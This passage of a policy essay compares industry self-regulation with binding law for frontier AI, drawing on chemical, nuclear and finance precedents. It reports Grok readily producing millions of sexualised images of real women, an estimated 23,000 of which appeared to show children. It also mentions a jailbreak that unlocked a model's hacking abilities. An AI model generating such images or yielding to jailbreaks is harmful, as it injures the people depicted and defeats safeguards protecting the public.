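AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning building defences against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair also doubted that the companies sincerely wanted more regulation while seeking permission to agree limits among themselves. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

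The suspicion has a commercial basis. Leading companies spend heavily to stay ahead of one another, and a joint slowdown would let all of them spend less while keeping their customers. Carmakers faced a similar suspicion in 1969, when the US Justice Department accused the largest American manufacturers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them and to ensure that no company moved first. The manufacturers settled without admitting the accusation.

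The companies also need an antitrust exemption for fewer activities than their request suggests. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for one before working on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate implies. Embedded evaluators, shared incident reports and common tests probably don't require an exemption, though a binding limit on speed probably would. Calling the whole idea a "ruse" therefore goes too far, even if a broad exemption would be a bad way to carry it out.

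Felstead, who also opposes a general exemption, suggests narrower ones. A federal law on joint research requires courts to judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow such agreements when a specific danger triggers them, for a limited time and subject to review. Another law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and Congress could extend it to dangers from AI models.

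Regulators could act without Congress. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and on 23 February 2026 asked for comments on replacing them, as a submission from the Mercatus Center notes. The Justice Department can also review a particular plan in advance. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated whether existing law was enough as an open question. Until someone settles it, the companies can lawfully cooperate on how carefully they work, but agreeing on how fast they work would carry legal risk.

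### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried to police themselves after an accident at one company damaged the whole industry's reputation. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 by adopting Responsible Care, a programme Canadian companies had started three years earlier. Members had to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, operating plants safely and talking to neighbours. In the early years they assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but is not known to have done so.

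Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the government, covering about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's releases with what was normal for its size and line of business, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals.

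Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. This need not count against the programme, since those companies had the most to improve, but members then improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

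One weakness of their comparison is that companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in other ways that affected their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, owned by 1,759 companies, 140 of which took part. Their statistical method uses differences in membership that a plant's own pollution did not cause.

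They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members were roughly three and a half years behind where they would otherwise have been. The figure depends on how well the method removes the effect of self-selection, but two studies using different methods found no benefit, and both suggest harm.

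The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents in a companion study, also from 2013, which estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. Managers probably followed the safety codes because an explosion would destroy their company's own plant, injure its workers and bring lawsuits. Routine pollution mostly harms neighbours, who may never be able to show which factory made them ill. The programme apparently worked where companies would themselves suffer from failure, which is also when Fudenberg and Koh's companies are willing to pace.

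The association later required members to be certified by outside auditors. Neither pollution study covers the period when certification was compulsory, so the studies cannot show how well audits work.

### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion and the accident turned many Americans against nuclear power. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

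Every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, a team of the institute's staff and experienced people from other operators spends up to two weeks at each plant, watches people work and gives the plant a score. The institute keeps the scores from the public, which encourages staff to speak openly, but shares them with the heads of the other operators at an annual meeting. The political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how badly chief executives wanted to avoid a poor score in front of their peers.

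A poor score also costs an operator money, because the insurer that covers damage to the plants considers the institute's scores when it sets premiums. The operators jointly own this insurer, so each helps pay for the others' accidents and has a financial interest in how carefully they work.

Federal law increases the operators' stake in each other's safety. If an accident causes more damage to the public than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. An operator can also expect regulators to shut down or restrict its plants after an accident elsewhere. Rees took his title from this mutual dependence.

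The institute is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can fine an operator or close a reactor. The institute needed that backing at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant it had criticised for years without getting managers to fix the problems. In March 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down, which stopped it from earning money. The institute then told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and both the chief executive and the president left in 1988.

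American plants became much more reliable. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. Plants produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% from the early 2000s. Researchers cannot tell how much of this the institute caused, because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the commission was tightening its own rules at the same time. Inspectors from both bodies also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

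The nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI companies lack. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies, so they could pass the cost of safety on to their customers and help other utilities run their plants better without losing business. Several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no general decline in safety after companies sold plants into competitive markets, and on some measures safety improved. Unplanned shutdowns are expensive for a company that depends on electricity sales, so it had a financial reason to operate carefully. Competition is therefore compatible with good self-policing, at least if carelessness costs the company money and a regulator monitors it.

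### How the accord compares

Six differences could explain why the nuclear operators did better than the chemical companies. The accord shares few of the nuclear institute's strengths.

| Feature | Responsible Care before audits | Nuclear operators' institute | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None required | Institute staff and people from other operators | An auditor that each company hires |
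| Who learns the results | Mainly the company itself | Heads of all the operators, and the insurer | The company's own board committee |
| Cost of a bad result | Expulsion, in theory | Higher premiums and embarrassment before peers | None specified |
| Shared cost of one company's accident | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation, compulsory payments and possible shutdowns | Damage to reputation and the threat of regulation |
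| Regulator behind it | Yes, for legal limits on pollution, but not for the codes | Yes, with inspectors at every plant | No regular inspector, only occasional intervention |
| Coverage | Members of the trade association | Every US operator | Six companies |

The accord improves on early Responsible Care by requiring an outside audit from the start. In most other respects, it is closer to the chemical programme than to the nuclear institute. Auditors report their findings to the audited company's board, so Google will not learn whether OpenAI's controls work. The accord therefore lacks both the embarrassment that motivated nuclear executives and the information that rivals need to trust one another. The companies could compare results at their regular meetings on standards, but none has promised to do so.

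An accident at one AI company can hurt the others. The Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's failure, but it led politicians to demand limits on the whole industry, and Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. A company can also gain from a rival's accident, because a customer who no longer trusts OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day, whereas a household in 1979 could not switch to a safer nuclear plant. No law makes the other signatories pay for damage that one of them causes, and they have no joint insurer.

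The signatories could close some of these gaps themselves. They could choose their auditors from a common list, apply the same tests and share the results, much as nuclear operators do. Antitrust law would probably allow this if they kept to safety and left out prices, customers and release dates. They could also set up a mutual insurer that charges careless members more, though insurers would struggle to price a kind of accident that has hardly ever happened.

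A regulator is harder to replace. The US government showed that it can stop a model when it made Anthropic withdraw two in June. But it used export controls, which Congress wrote for a different purpose, and it has no standing inspectors in the laboratories or published standard for when it will step in. The nuclear institute could warn a stubborn operator what the commission would do if the operator ignored its advice, but an auditor working under the accord cannot give a comparable warning.

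## Binding rules: sexualised images and frontier AI laws

Unlike an auditor working under the White House accord, a government can fine a company, block its product or ban a harmful use. In 2026 several governments turned to these powers because of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Grok's pictures of real people

OpenAI, Google and most other large developers forbid sexualised images of real people who have not consented, and they filter requests for them, though imperfectly. WIRED reported in December 2025 that users could get Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis. But xAI's chatbot, Grok, complied far more readily. It also had an account on X, the social network xAI owned, so a user could reply to a stranger's photo, ask Grok to undress her, and have the result posted publicly.

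Requests surged on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% of these, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

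The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. About 65% were sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported the Center's extrapolated totals of 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. Allowing for sampling error alone, the number for children could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The Center counted swimwear as sexualised, so not every picture was illegal. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, which is more than the sample supports.

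X seems to have gained from the attention. On 6 January its head of product wrote that engagement over the previous days had been the highest in the company's history, though he did not mention the images.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 January | X limits Grok's image creation on the network to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation |
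| 14 January | X says Grok's account will no longer show real people in revealing clothing; California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 16 January | California orders xAI to stop producing such images |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| March | A court in Amsterdam orders xAI to stop undressing people in the Netherlands, or pay €100,000 a day |
| Early December | An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools takes effect |

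X changed Grok twice within two weeks, before any government had fined it over the images. Investigations, blocks and public anger came at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within weeks, after X promised better safeguards.

The changes were also incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The easiest substitute for Grok on X was xAI's own Grok app and website, where the limits did not apply and users could still make sexual images in private.

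### Whether the supply moved elsewhere

People could have switched to other companies' tools after January, but it is unclear how many did. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that undress people in photos. The sites had drawn 200 million visits in six months.

But those sites reached far fewer people than Grok. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. Grok posted that many sexualised images of women about every five hours. The comparison is rough because videos take more work than pictures, but it helps explain why the large developers' restraint had some value even while anyone determined could find a tool. When harm grows with the number of users, a tool inside an app that millions of people already use can do far more harm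 than one on an obscure website.

The case also supports part of the argument against voluntary restraint. One company with a large audience undid much of what its rivals had achieved by refusing, and they could not stop it.

### Laws on sexualised images

The United States already had a law on such images, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, even if AI made the image. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The duty did not yet apply in January 2026, because platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process.

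The act would have covered little of what Grok produced anyway, because its definition requires nudity or sexual content more explicit than a bikini. It also requires platforms to remove images one at a time, after a victim has found each image and asked. At the rate the Center estimated, Grok could post about 550,000 sexualised images in 48 hours. The act does not require developers to stop their models from making these images.

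The new EU ban does address the tools themselves, but Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed it. The Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. X had filed three annual risk reports, and none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that for most of 2025 Grok's safety team had only two or three people. The Commission's investigation was still open in December, more than ten months after it began.

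Her criticism of the enforcement is fair, and a binding rule that lets a company decide which of its products to assess has much the same weakness as a voluntary pledge. But the Digital Services Act's duty to assess such risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines. A ban on nudification tools can also cover Grok's separate app and the small websites that offer only nudification.

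### What three frontier AI laws require

Laws written for the most capable AI models mostly deal with other dangers, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

| Law | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data; for the most capable models, also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
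| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

None of these rules lists uses that a model must refuse, although the EU's act separately bans some practices, such as nudification. The EU comes closest to controlling what developers sell, because it requires them to reduce serious risks and lets the Commission restrict or recall a model. California and New York mainly require disclosure. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most fraud, surveillance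 and sexualised images fall outside that definition.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after its sponsors agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law, and the amendments removed the ban.

The most forceful part of SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows how much a company's obligations depend on the wording it chooses. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons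 within 30 days, so Anthropic could weaken its policy, as it did in February 2026, without breaking this rule.

The penalties differ widely. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Under the EU's law, a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The EU's powers to enforce these duties began only on 2 August 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, and no fine under any of the three laws is publicly known.

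Amodei supported the two American laws, but in June 2026 he called for much more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had favoured transparency while the risks were still too vague to write good rules about. He thought Mythos had ended that period.

### The order that removed two models

The US federal government had no such law, but it stopped a model faster than any of these authorities. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under it, developers could ask whether a new model was a "covered frontier model" and let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance.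 CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little interest in regulating AI.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

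According to press reports, another American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people (Fortune, 2026). It said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new models.

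The order's legal basis was doubtful. The department had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet was not an export if the customer received no code or technology. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. Such letters are normally secret and concern particular buyers of chips or equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented and noted that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

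On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls entirely, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

The order did produce better safeguards within three weeks. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, so the order had the same weakness as restraint by a single company under the replacement argument. Anthropic also said that other companies' models shared the flaw, in which case the order removed one supplier and left the others.

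### Whether this amounts to licensing

The government soon acted on a second company, OpenAI. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its late June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had turned out to be an involuntary system of prior approval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought OpenAI's case showed that Anthropic had not been an exception.

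The White House rejected this description. As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in July, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. That accurately describes the executive order, but a company that had just seen its rival lose two products could reasonably treat a request as an instruction. The Center for American Progress calls the system voluntary "in name only".

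Developers in June had no published standard to meet. An ordinary licensing system would at least have told them what they had to do. An applicant for a pilot's licence, for example, knows the tests and can appeal if the examiner breaks the rules. In October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Before the letter to Anthropic, Heath (2026) had already objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order relied on broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

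Secrecy also weakens the effect on safety. If the government doesn't disclose what would lead it to block a model, companies cannot prepare or be sure that officials will treat them and their rivals equally. The government has particular reason to publish its standards because it is also a major customer and was fighting Anthropic in court over military uses.

### Proposals for a federal law

On 29 September, opponents blocked a federal bill that would have made review of frontier models mandatory. Six companies signed the White House accord the same day. With the bill blocked, companies had only the accord and a framework, both voluntary, and the possibility of another letter.

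Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block a model. It objected in June to the way the government did so, and had already proposed a law modelled on aviation safety. Under that proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over an AI system; and
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

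The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable, with protections against favouritism. The Decoder adds that companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator, and a system of ratings and assignments would keep them from choosing the most lenient one. That system addresses the accord's main weakness, which is that each company picks its own auditor.

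In November, Amodei extended the plan to models that companies use only internally. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that, under the extended plan, the government could stop a training run as well as a release if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Parekh compares this to a licence to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in Amodei's essay.

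The proposed law would also make companies wait 60–90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to Parekh. Amodei apparently thinks a wait at least four times as long is right if every company has to observe it, so the difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits voluntary restraint.

OpenAI published its own essay the same day. It called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but gave governments no role in enforcing them. In the essay, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, so both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down that autumn.

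The federal government has tried to remove state AI rules as well as make binding rules of its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure never became law. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements and mostly lets states go further. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a federal law more likely, but the president would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

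### Would rules at home help rivals abroad?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes three assumptions behind the claim, which opponents of regulation often argue, that a country that slows its own companies only helps its rivals. The assumptions are that a lead gained by avoiding rules will last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that a country is safer for being ahead even if its AI has few safeguards. On the first, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so giving up safeguards for speed brought very little lasting advantage.

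That evidence is also a problem for regulation, because if foreign developers catch up within months, a national rule delays a dangerous capability only that long unless other countries adopt it too. Abiri is less convincing on the costs of regulation. Much of the research on whether regulation harms innovation concerns environmental rules, where reviews have found small effects on competitiveness. Those findings may not apply to AI, because a carmaker can spread the cost of cleaner engines over many years, while an AI company may lose its lead within a few months.

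Amodei's 90-day waiting period would delay American progress by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. But several such waits in a row could use up a good part of the 93-day lead that Raschka calculated over the best Chinese open-weight model. That risk is one reason Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while the United States slows down.

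The EU's duties apply to any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based, so a Chinese or American developer gains no advantage in Europe by training its model at home. But the duties do not protect Europe from attacks by people using a model elsewhere.

### Would the largest companies write the rules?

Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when it asked for the race to slow down. It was also telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. A company in that position could use regulation to protect its lead.

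Thomas (2026) replies in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of tests and reports would hardly keep out a serious newcomer. This is a good reply as long as the rules cover only the largest developers, as SB 53's heaviest duties do. It would be much weaker if a law also covered companies that adapt cheap open-weight models, because an outside evaluation could be a large expense for those companies.

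The details of the rule matter more than who asked for it. A limit tied to dangerous capabilities would restrict the leading company first, because its models would reach the limit first, while a rule that freezes everyone's progress at the current level would protect the leader. Amodei prefers a capability limit to a cap on computing power, and Anthropic's experience in June gives the company an obvious reason to care about how officials use such authority. But even a well-designed limit could favour the richest companies, because those behind the leader would have to meet the same safety standard with less money.

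### Can a law reach models that anyone can download?

Neither a government nor a developer can recall model weights once they are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if they apply at the right points. For instance, a government can restrict the chips that developers need for training or require tests before publication. American courts may limit the government's power to require tests. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings leaves the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

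How much downloadable models weaken regulation depends on the harm. Anyone with some skill can already download a model and make sexualised images at home, but Grok caused damage on a much larger scale by offering this ability to everyone on X. Laws that cover large platforms, app stores and the people who publish the images can therefore prevent much of the harm without controlling downloaded models.

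Creating a virus or attacking a hospital is different because one skilled user may be enough to cause the harm. In these cases, rules for large companies protect people only until a comparable open-weight model appears, which has recently taken about half a year for hacking. After that, governments have to rely on other defences, such as screening DNA orders and fixing security flaws in software.

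### A regulator that the industry runs

American finance has long combined self-regulation with binding rules. A firm that trades securities for customers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry pays for through fees. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them and can fine them or ban them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals. In 2024 Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* suggested FINRA as one model for AI safety standards, and Thomas has since worked out what an AI version could look like:

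1. Congress creates a supervising agency and requires every developer above a certain size to join an industry regulator.
2. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that included every major American developer except xAI in April 2026, becomes that regulator.
3. Each company gets a seat on its board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves.
4. The regulator sets tests and safety rules. Small changes take effect at once, while larger ones need public comment and the agency's approval.
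5. A company that breaks the rules faces fines, suspension of its model or, in extreme cases, a ban on operating.

If a new model scored above a set limit on a test of biological knowledge, its developer would have to pass further tests before release. The regulator could suspend the model if the developer released it without passing them, and the agency could sue if the regulator failed to act.

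This would remove several weaknesses of the White House accord. No American developer could stay out, developers would be penalised for bad results, and companies could agree on safety standards without fear of antitrust law. The regulator could also pay market salaries, which a government agency usually cannot. In the first payoff table above, waiting would become the better choice for both companies if the loss from a suspension exceeded the gain from a head start.

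The history of finance also shows how competitors can misuse such a body. In 1994 researchers found that traders on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The traders' own association was supposed to supervise them, and the SEC later demanded more public representatives on its governing board. Thomas thinks a new regulator could build on this lesson, but an AI regulator would be harder to keep independent. It might have a dozen members, each rich and politically powerful, and any rule that slowed them all down would also save them money. The supervising agency would need enough expertise of its own to tell safety rules from rules that mainly protect profits.

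Thomas would also limit the regulator to catastrophic risks, so it would have had no authority over Grok's images. The regulator also could not bind a developer such as Z.ai, which can publish a model's weights from China without selling anything in the United States.
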